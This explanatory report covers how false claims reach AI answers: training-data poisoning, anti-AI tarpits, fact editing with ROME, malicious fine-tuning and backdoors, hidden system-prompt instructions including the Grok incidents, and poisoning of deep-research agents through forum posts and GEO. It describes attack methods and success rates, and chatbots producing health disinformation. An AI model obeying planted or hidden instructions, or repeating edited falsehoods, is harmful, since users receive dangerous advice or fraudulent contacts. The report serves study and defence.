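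Some developers now have an AI system rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. After rewriting, only 1.2% of the documents in which Graf and colleagues had planted gibberish still contained it. But 65.3% of the documents with a planted claim that one product or company was better than another still made the claim. An AI system that paraphrases a fluent false sentence tends to produce another one.

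Some opponents of AI companies try to sabotage AI training by running tools that feed bad text to the software that collects web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three of these tools. One is a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, and the other two are "tarpits", which trap visiting software in an endless maze of generated pages. The web archive Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three public addresses where such tools run. One tarpit page of randomly assembled text had also reached FineWeb, a released training set. Text from these tools can therefore enter training data, but no false claim is known to have done so this way.

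The same study tested whether standard filters would stop the errors. The researchers checked 322 documents from the poisoning service by hand and found at least one defect in 68% of them. Of the text documents, 41.8% stated a fabricated fact. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering process, compared with 95% of real code. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of tarpit pages that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a document looks like normal writing or code, but they don't check whether it is true.

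None of this means that a public chatbot has learned a falsehood from such a tool. The role of training data is harder to judge for propaganda campaigns such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, because a chatbot may also find their pages through a live search.

### Dilution and later training

The effect of planted text depends on how much other text is in the training set. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on planted comparisons between Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They measured how often the models gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the planted side on held-out questions. Models trained without planted text did so a little over half the time. When 0.1% of the training tokens were planted, the figure rose to between 71% and 74%.

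They report planted text as a share of all tokens, but their results also allow a rough test of whether the share or the amount matters more. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% planted text therefore processed about 260,000 planted tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% processed about 280,000, and its score rose by 11.1 points, despite training on eleven times as much other text. So before later training, a planted preference seems to behave much like a backdoor, with the amount mattering more than the share. However, larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

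This comparison does not test dilution by accurate text that contradicts the false claim, which should matter most. Ordinary web text does not settle whether Citroën is better than Renault, so little of it contradicted the planted sentences. Far more text contradicts the claim that vaccines cause some disease. Alber and colleagues still measured a rise in harmful answers about vaccines, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on accurate text to counteract false claims.

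The number of pages an attacker would have to post on depends on whether the amount of planted text matters or its share of the training data. If the amount matters, 280,000 tokens would take 5,600 comments of 50 tokens each. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to post on about 4.3 million pages, whatever the size of the training set. If the share matters, matching 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set would take about 1.5 billion pages. A well-funded campaign could conceivably reach 4.3 million pages, though it would be hard to hide, but reaching 1.5 billion is not realistic through comments alone.

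Later training is the other main reason for doubt. Graf and colleagues gave their models instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers, and these examples contained no planted text. The table shows how much planting 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised the preference score, measured before and after this step.

| Parameters | Rise before instruction tuning (points) | Rise after (points) | Share of the effect left |
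|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

In the two largest models, under 15% of the effect remained. A rise of 2.6 points is equivalent to a changed answer on one or two of the 60 held-back questions, which is close to nothing. The wording of the planted text also made some difference. Graf and colleagues got these figures with text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When they removed the labels so that the text read like ordinary prose, the effect in the largest model disappeared after instruction tuning.

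Other experiments make it risky to assume from this trend that planted preferences would be harmless in commercial models, which are far larger and go through much more later training. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs survived two rounds of later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used different examples for those rounds and gave their largest model much less text for its size, and either difference could explain why their results disagree with those of Graf and colleagues. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse trend for a backdoor that controlled an AI agent's actions, which survived later training more strongly in larger models. A backdoor is not a belief, but the result shows that later training does not reliably remove what a model learned earlier, and that size alone does not protect a model.

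People who use AI in languages with little text online may be the most exposed. Graf and colleagues expect that planted text could more easily make up a large share of the text in such a language, and there would be fewer accurate pages to contradict it. They tested only English, so this is still a prediction.

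## Changes to a model's weights and hidden instructions

Someone who has a copy of a model, or runs a product built on it, can manipulate it directly. They can overwrite a fact in the weights, train the model further on false answers or add a hidden instruction, and they can check that the change works before anyone else uses the model. Someone who posts false text on the web, by contrast, depends on a developer collecting it and on its effect surviving later training.

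### Overwriting one fact

Weight editing replaces a single association stored in a model and leaves the rest nearly intact. Part of each layer of a language model works somewhat like a lookup table. When the model processes the word "insulin", this part forms a list of numbers k, called a key, and multiplies it by a grid of weights W. The result, v = Wk, is another list of numbers that encodes what the model has learned about insulin, such as that it treats high blood sugar. An editor finds the layer that holds the association, calculates the v* that would produce a false answer, and adjusts W so that Wk equals v*.

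The same adjustment moves the result for any other key k′ by

(u·k′ / u·k) × (v* − v)

Here u·k′ measures how much k′ overlaps with u, a list of numbers the editor chooses so that most keys hardly overlap with it. The result for an unrelated word like "Paris" should barely change, but the result for a similar drug may change a lot.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited the weights of four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. They changed only 1.1% of the weights. The edited models gave the false completion a much higher probability and the correct one a lower one, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The falsehoods also appeared in longer answers. One edited model kept describing nitroprusside, which lowers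 blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same, so a general test of the model's language would not have revealed the change.

The effect was weaker on exam questions. Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements, each aimed at a question from the US medical licensing exam, and edited Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to include them. The edited model's answers differed from the original's 36% of the time, and the changed answers did not necessarily match the planted falsehoods.

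High success rates for editing partly reflect how researchers measure success. In a common test, the software gives the model the correct earlier words of the target answer as it checks each word, and ignores anything the model would have added afterwards. Chatbots don't get this help in ordinary use. When Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed it in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. ROME, an editing method close to the one Han and colleagues used, did better than most. On a standard set of false statements, models edited with ROME gave the planted answer 84–88% of the time when the question used the same wording as the edit, and 42–49% of the time when it didn't. Making 1,000 edits one after another cut the average success rate of the methods to about 10%. This would make it hard to change a large body of medical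 information, but a company promoting one drug may need only one edit.

Some edits may also change a model's answers without changing what it treats as true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used negated sentences and fact-checking questions to show that even leading methods often rely on shortcuts that don't connect the new fact to its meaning. A user might therefore get a better answer by asking an edited model whether a claim is true than by asking an open question.

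Tests on somewhat newer models suggest that editing does more collateral damage than the unchanged perplexity implies. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested edited versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Editing with ROME raised the rate of planted answers from 21–24% to 87–99%, but the models scored only 41–50% on locality, which measures how well answers to questions outside the edit stay the same. The paper nevertheless concludes that malicious edits largely preserve a model's general abilities and are hard to detect. Both results could hold if the damage falls mainly on facts close to the edited ones, which general tests rarely cover. Another method scored about 95% on locality, but only because it hardly changed the models, and planted answers became no more common.

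These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how well single-fact edits work in the largest open models.

### Malicious fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It takes more data than editing one fact, but it can change how a model handles a whole type of request. Some companies that keep their models' weights secret sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can alter their own versions of those models too.

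*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested malicious fine-tuning and hidden instructions. The researchers gave models summaries of real hospital patients' notes and asked for advice on COVID-19 vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. Hidden instructions made the models argue against the vaccine, add a dangerous pair of drugs or order unnecessary scans. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmful answers to 1,000 notes and tested them on 200 others. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

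| Model and recommendation | Unaltered | With hidden instruction | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o: MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: MRI scan | 36.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

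The Llama model has 70 billion parameters, far more than the models in the editing experiments, and it was more vulnerable than the older Llama 2 models. GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4. Harmful answers became more common as the researchers raised the share of harmful training examples, so a few harmful examples in a large clean set would have produced far fewer harmful answers.

Yang and colleagues used three public sets of medical questions to compare versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on harmful answers with versions fine-tuned on good ones. The harmful version scored 2.7 points higher in one comparison and 6.5 points lower in another, so the effect on ordinary medical performance was less uniform than their description of it as "negligible" suggests. But a hospital would have trouble noticing even a 6.5-point drop, because it would not have an otherwise identical model without the harmful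 training for comparison.

Odd advice would not reveal the manipulation either, because unaltered models disagreed so much with each other. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient in the test, while Llama 2 70B recommended it for only 8% of them. A doctor whose AI system advised against vaccination could easily attribute the advice to the system's normal caution. The altered models also gave reasons for their advice, such as how a vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness.

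Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagined a security team that uses a model to decide which computer alerts to investigate. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on 1,000 invented alerts, 85% of them benign, together with malicious alerts from a user called Alice that they had labelled benign. In testing, both models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. Their overall accuracy was 82.7%, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, so a team choosing by accuracy would have preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals.

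This is weaker evidence for a hidden backdoor than it looks. If the test alerts had the same mix, a model that called every alert benign would have scored 85% and would also have dismissed everything from Alice. Even the Qwen model trained only on correct labels dismissed 71% of her malicious alerts. The overall scores therefore can't show whether the altered models singled Alice out or dismissed nearly everyone's alerts. A security team could tell the difference by counting missed attacks separately from false alarms.

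### Instructions the user never sees

A hidden instruction requires no training and no access to the weights. Developers train models to follow the system prompt because businesses need to control their own products. A model that reliably follows a bank's instructions may just as reliably follow an instruction to mislead. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a hidden instruction changed GPT-4o's vaccine advice more than fine-tuning did. But such instructions can adapt less well to different kinds of text. The researchers had designed the vaccine instruction around hospital notes, and it had limited success with GPT-4 when they switched to published case summaries that included the patients' outcomes.

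In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Annals of Internal Medicine, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues tested whether the big developers' safeguards would stop a company from setting up a chatbot to give false health information. Using the interfaces through which businesses rent models, they instructed five models to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone. The instructions also called for fabricated references attributed to reputable sources, according to the University of South Australia (UniSA, 2025). The researchers then asked each chatbot ten questions, twice each.

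GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The false answers included claims that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. In the expected-loss formula, the chance that a planted falsehood appears was therefore 100% for four of the five models on these questions. The test used only ten questions, but the difference between Claude and the other models is too large to be due to chance. It shows that a developer can make a model refuse some malicious instructions from the developer's own business customers.

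The same researchers also studied the GPT Store, where OpenAI lets people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They were able to create a similar disinformation chatbot there. They also searched for publicly available ones that seemed to give false health answers, and RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports a disinformation rate of 97% for publicly available chatbots in the store. That figure does not represent a typical chatbot there, because the researchers were looking for bad examples. It also does not show that the makers meant to deceive anyone, since some may believe what their chatbots say about miracle diets.

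In November 2025 much the same team tested newer models in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues). This time they typed requests for health disinformation into six public chatbots, as any user could. They asked directly in 30 prompts and used role-play or fiction as a cover in 60 more. The table shows how many of each set of 30 prompts produced disinformation.

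| Chatbot | Direct request | Role-play | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

This result is encouraging for ChatGPT and Claude, but the test differed from the earlier experiment because the users themselves asked for the falsehoods. A model might refuse users and still follow a business customer's instructions to lie. The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot, which ran closely related OpenAI models, suggests that safeguards depend heavily on the product around the model. Safeguards can also get worse over time, as Copilot had rejected every direct request in a similar test in 2023.

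*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, by other researchers, found similar weaknesses. The researchers again requested medical disinformation openly rather than through hidden instructions. Two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly all of it over as many as four rounds of prompting, and an OpenAI model in Copilot produced 70%.

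### The changes to Grok

Apart from the GPT Store chatbots, all of these manipulations were experiments. The best-documented real case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on his social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked whether the photo was true. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok replied with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers.

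xAI gave its explanation the next day. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, the company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke xAI's policies. The company also admitted that whoever made it had got around the review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts.

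The statement, as Gizmodo quotes it, does not identify who made the change, but Newsday attributes it to an xAI employee. Gizmodo speculates that it was Musk, who has often promoted the same idea about South Africa, but concedes that it has no proof. The day before the change, Grok had contradicted a post shared by Musk which claimed that a display of white crosses marked murdered white farmers. Grok replied that the crosses represented farmers of any race.

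Grok's answer to Golbeck called the genocide claim "highly controversial" and presented arguments for it, so it was slanted rather than flatly false. No one is known to have made a harmful decision because of it. The incident matters more as evidence of how quickly one person can change what a public chatbot tells people. People noticed within hours because the instruction affected unrelated conversations, which Golbeck thought was a mistake by whoever wrote it. If Grok had raised the subject only when people asked about South Africa, the change could have lasted much longer.

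Users had found a similar change in February of that year, an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it after complaints. Users found the instruction because they could read Grok's system prompt.

Publishing a prompt helps only if the published text matches the one in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and Nazi references. xAI blamed a code update that had changed the chatbot's behaviour in undesirable ways, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). If that account is right, this was an error and not manipulation. But Willison pointed out that an instruction xAI blamed did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

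An owner can also change a model's answers openly, or partly openly. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" and said he was working on it. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, as Fortune (2025) reported. The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by rerunning Grok with its past system prompts on 41 political questions from a survey organisation, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July, updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A shift in political opinion is not misinformation in itself, but the results suggest that a short instruction is an imprecise way to change a model's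 views across many subjects, even for the company's owner.

### Altered copies and who answers for them

An altered open-weight model can reach people who have never heard of the person who altered it. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights on a model-sharing website such as Hugging Face. Someone else downloads them, fine-tunes the model for medical use and uploads the result under a new name. A software firm then builds a product on this version and sells it to a hospital, where doctors see only the product's name. Hospitals have good reason to use open-weight models because they can run them on their own computers, without sending patient records to an outside company.

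Anyone who handles the model along the way can change it and pass it on. Han and colleagues argue that a false fact edited into the original would carry over into the versions that others fine-tune from it. This is plausible but not certain, because later training considerably weakened planted preferences in some of the pretraining experiments. *Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of model editing, describes an experiment in which edited models also passed falsehoods to unaltered models, with more success as their conversations went on.

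*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of PoisonGPT used the editing method ROME to plant misinformation in GPT-J, an open model, and put the altered copy on Hugging Face to show how people might unknowingly download it. Das and colleagues tried both editing and fine-tuning on BioGPT, a small medical model, for instance to make it recommend Mesna instead of Tylenol for a breast cancer patient's pain. Fine-tuning produced more fluent answers, while the edited models were sometimes incoherent, which might alert a careful reader. PoisonGPT was made as a warning, and the other altered models described here come from experiments, so there is much stronger evidence that altered copies can mislead people than that they have done so.

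An attacker can manipulate a model's answers without changing its weights. A medical chatbot may pass a patient's question through plug-ins and other software from several suppliers before it reaches the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that a compromised component can insert instructions or fabricated clinical evidence without the user's knowledge. The hospital's own system prompt would still look normal.

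In these cases the company that sells the product is also a victim and has good reason to find the fault. When the company is the manipulator, it decides what its own review process allows and can test a false answer until it sounds convincing. Han and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants a model to favour its own product, and Yang and colleagues include healthcare providers among those who might gain. A clinic that sells MRI scans could write the hidden instruction itself, and it would also be the one to receive patients' complaints about the chatbot's advice.

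## False content placed where AI assistants search

Someone who can't change a model's weights or hidden instructions may still be able to change the text it retrieves. Many AI systems search the web before they answer, and many websites let anyone with an account post. A false forum comment can therefore mislead a chatbot's users even when nobody has tampered with the model.

### From the question to the answer

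Suppose a driver asks an AI system for a cheaper alternative to AAA, the American motoring club that provides roadside assistance. The system turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a list of pages, each with an extract of about 25 words, called a snippet. Some systems use only the snippets, while others fetch the full pages. The system then selects passages, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links.

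A planted passage can reach an AI system when a search engine returns the page containing it. A moderator may delete the passage first, or the search engine may rank the page too low. The website may also refuse to send the full page to the AI system, as Reddit does with simple automated requests, so that the system receives only the search snippet. If the system does receive the full page, it may stop reading before it reaches the passage. A model that reads the passage may still leave it out of the answer.

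The selection step differs a lot between systems. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe how three openly published systems do it. All three are deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long report with sources. Co-STORM stages a conversation between several AI agents and cuts off the web text at 1,000 words for each turn. STORM allows 4,000 words. OmniThink divides pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of its report. To measure the match, it represents each text as a list of numbers and calculates

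cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Filtering by this score removes off-topic passages, but a false sentence about roadside assistance can score as high as a true one.

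Planted text can affect answers as soon as the search engine has copied the altered page, because the model doesn't need to be trained on it first. The attacker doesn't need to guess how people will word their questions, as long as the same page keeps appearing in the results.

### A few pages behind many reports

Deep-research agents search widely and compare sources, which should make them hard to fool with one page. To measure how widely they search, Zhang and his co-authors gave the three systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a Comcast internet contract. The systems used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers picked topics on which people value advice from strangers and manipulation might be profitable, so their figures don't describe web searches in general.

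Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. An attacker needs pages that come up again and again, so the researchers calculated each page's recurrence:

Recurrence = questions on the topic that lead to the page / all questions on the topic

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products. STORM retrieved 163 user-written pages that each appeared for at least two questions on the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. These counts varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 such pages on cancelling Comcast, but no system had more than one on weight-loss supplements, where other kinds of source probably dominate the search results.

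STORM and Co-STORM had 37 of these recurring pages in common, so comparing their reports would not always expose a planted claim.

For commercial systems, outsiders can see only the pages a report cites, and the system may have read others. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written pages, and at least one such page recurred in every topic. OpenAI Deep Research cited three such pages in 176 reports, or 0.4% of its citations. By this measure OpenAI's product looks much less exposed, though it may have read forum pages without citing them. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that outsiders could easily alter 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

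### How often planted text reached the report

The researchers then tested what would happen if someone altered one of these pages. To do this without posting anything online, they used software that intercepted the search results on the way to the AI system and added a short passage promoting an invented product or business. The software added the passage only when the search had already returned the chosen page, so the planted text could not affect whether the page appeared in the results.

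In the main test they added about 13 words to the end of a snippet. For each system and topic, they chose the user-written page that had come up most often in earlier runs. They recorded whether the system received the planted text (exposure), whether the report cited the altered page, and whether it mentioned the invented name. No report mentioned the name without exposure, so

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

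For STORM this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%. The table gives results for all three systems with one altered page. The first three columns of figures cover all runs, and the last covers only runs in which the system received the planted text.

| System | Exposure | Cited the page | Mentioned the name | Mentioned the name, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
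| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the attacker's content 38–51% of the time, but that range matches the rate of mentions given exposure. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the invented name, which is still a high rate for one sentence on one page.

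A report can cite an altered page without repeating its planted claim, for example by citing a Reddit thread for something an honest user wrote there. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, because it adds every snippet to its store of findings, but only about half of those reports named the product.

Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rate of mentions to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. Altering every page the systems retrieved from a whole forum section raised STORM's rate to 51%, but OmniThink's fell to 20%, even though it received planted text in 86% of runs. More exposure doesn't always produce more mentions, at least in a system that filters passages by relevance.

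On the Comcast questions, Co-STORM mentioned the invented name more often when the planted text was longer. With about 8 words, it cited the page every time but mentioned the name only 15% of the time. With about 21 words, it mentioned the name in every exposed run. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50% with no clear pattern, even when the text grew to 131 words, probably because the relevance filter determined the outcome before the passage reached the model.

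A snippet is a favourable place for an attacker because 13 added words make up about a third of the resulting text. The researchers therefore also tested full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of threads with a median length of around 1,000. They altered three pages per topic, and the planted words made up only 0.5–3.9% of all the text the systems retrieved. When exposed to the planted text, Co-STORM mentioned the invented name 52.5% of the time, STORM 40.6% and OmniThink 29.7%.

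The full-page test altered three pages, and these rates were 9 to 12 points lower in every system than with three altered snippets. Exposure also fell, so the overall rate of mentions dropped from 33–46% to 18–31%. Longer pages therefore give some protection, though far less than the tiny share of planted text might suggest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that full pages weaken the attack only modestly, but they compare these rates with those for a single altered snippet.

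The subject made a large difference. Once exposed to the false content, STORM recommended or at least named the invented roadside assistance company in every report, but it never named the invented cryptocurrency investment. Co-STORM named the cryptocurrency in 30% of exposed runs and OmniThink in 22%. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. That would be welcome, since people can lose a lot of money on them. These differences are rough because each topic had only about 16 questions on average, and fewer exposed runs.

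### An invented supplement

After an early draft of the study attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements changed their moderation practices and said that people were already posting material there to influence AI answers. The researchers responded with a test on supplements, which had hardly featured in their main results because few user-written pages about them recurred.

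The researchers collected posts from the previous two years in which people were deciding whether to take something. They kept the posts about data voids, which here are compounds with little or no authoritative evidence that they work. Many of these compounds lack approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers turned the posts into 460 questions and gave them to Co-STORM, along with planted snippets promoting a compound that does not exist.

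Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%). It cited the text for 97 of them and named the fake compound in 46 reports, which is 46.5% of the exposed reports and 10% of all reports. The 10% figure better reflects how often a person asking such a question would get a report naming the compound if the attacker's text were in place. It is also an upper limit on the share of reports that recommended the compound, because the researchers counted any report that named it and would have included one that said there was no evidence for it.

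The questions came from Reddit posts, which probably made Reddit pages more likely to appear in the search results. A patient who asks about a common medicine is likely to get pages from health authorities, so the risk from this kind of attack would be much smaller.

### From the simulation to the web

In these experiments, the planted text is already on the page, so P(enters) in the expected-loss formula is 1 and the experiments measure P(appears | enters). If moderators deleted half of the planted comments before a search engine copied them, STORM's overall rate of mentions would fall from 37% to about 19%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive. Survival evidently varies, since one editor of Chinese Wikipedia invented hundreds of articles about Russian history that went undetected for over a decade.

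The simulated attacker also had some advantages over a real one. The researchers chose which pages to alter by watching the searches the AI systems had made for the same questions, whereas a real attacker would usually have to infer those pages from a public search engine. When the researchers had a model write the planted passages, they showed it 80% of the questions on the topic. But they put the text at the end of the page, the worst position for an attacker, and a real attacker might get a comment moved up by having other accounts vote for it.

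Search results also change, so a page that comes up often may later be a poor target. OmniThink had retrieved the same video for every question in the product-comparison group, but in the attack test with one altered page, it received no planted text for any of those questions.

The most important gap is that the experiments did not test commercial products. The researchers could not intercept searches that run on OpenAI's or Google's own computers, and testing those systems would have meant publishing false claims that real people might read. The attack rates therefore apply to three research systems running on an old, small model. Newer models may be better at ignoring an unsupported recommendation from a stranger, but these experiments can't show whether they are. Evidence about commercial chatbots has to come from their answers to real web content.

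### When optimisation becomes deception

Businesses want to appear in AI assistants' answers. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing pages so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite them. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to move pages higher in ordinary search results. That work supports an industry worth more than $80 billion a year. According to Zhang and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues were the first to treat GEO as a formal optimisation problem, and they showed that authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in an AI system's answer. Marketing firms say that GEO raises their clients' profits, but the evidence comes from anecdotes and the firms' own case studies.

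Much GEO is harmless, and some of it helps users. An airline that puts its real phone number on a clear, up-to-date page helps AI systems find the right number and makes it harder for a fraudster to get a fake one into their answers. A hotel that adds accurate statistics about its rooms may win customers from a rival without saying anything false.

GEO becomes deceptive when the text is false or hides its source. A false phone number is clearly disinformation. A paid recommendation posted as if by an ordinary customer is a less clear case, because the product may be good, but both the reader and the AI system take it for independent advice. Honest and dishonest publishers can use the same techniques. The planted passages in the deep-research experiments were rewritten using GEO methods, which can give an unsupported claim the same authoritative tone as a well-supported one.

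Inventing a claim may be enough to mislead an AI assistant if nobody else writes about the subject. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that the journalist was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. No reliable page would have contradicted this, because news outlets don't report that a journalist has never entered an eating contest.

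Criminals can use the same methods. *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GEO doubles the chance of phishing pages appearing in ChatGPT's answers. These pages imitate real sites to steal passwords or card details. How much the doubling matters depends on the original chance, because twice one in a thousand is only one in five hundred.

### Fake support lines and fake shops

In September 2026 Israeli security researchers described a campaign they named Dark Sourcery, which spreads false contact details for well-known companies. It resembles the fraud that caught Alex Rivlin but is larger in scale. The attackers post messages, reviews, PDF files and fake support pages, written to suit both search engines and AI systems. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes present the false phone number or link as the company's own, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты*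 (2026).

The researchers' detection system found such attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Emirates, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. A caller who wants to change a flight reaches a person who offers to do it, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would. An earlier report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), says the campaign used GEO methods to make models more likely to use the attackers' sources and present them as reliable.

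The figure of 374 is the number of brands the attackers targeted. It doesn't measure how often customers asking about one of those brands get the wrong phone number, because a brand counts the same whether the number appears in one answer or in thousands. It also doesn't count the people who called the number or paid. The campaign is good evidence that criminals now write for AI systems and sometimes succeed in getting a false answer shown, but it can't provide the other probabilities in the expected-loss formula.

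Responsibility for fixing the problem is unclear. Google told the researchers that such misinformation fell outside its programme for reporting security flaws. That makes some sense if a flaw means a software fault, because the search worked as designed and found a page containing false information, but the distinction is of little use to users.

A test of shopping advice comes closer to measuring how often AI answers expose people to fraud. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including where to buy their products and whether they had regional websites. Landymore reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real shops, used the names of defunct ones or sold imitation goods. They appeared more often in answers about small brands and regional websites, which fits the idea that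 manipulation is easiest where reliable pages are scarce.

Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. ChatGPT warned shoppers more often than the others did, in 24% of such answers. About 6% of all ChatGPT's answers in the test showed a risky site without a warning.

Not all of these sites are cases of retrieval poisoning. A fraudster may have built a fake shop to catch people using ordinary search, and an AI system may have picked it up by accident. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver also found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers, including copies of well-known brands' defunct websites designed to steal bank details. Such sites are clearly meant to defraud people, but it is harder to establish whether they were also meant to influence an AI system.

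The percentages also measure only the AI assistants' answers, not how many shoppers would have paid or how many would have found the same sites through an ordinary search.

### A false report of a president's death

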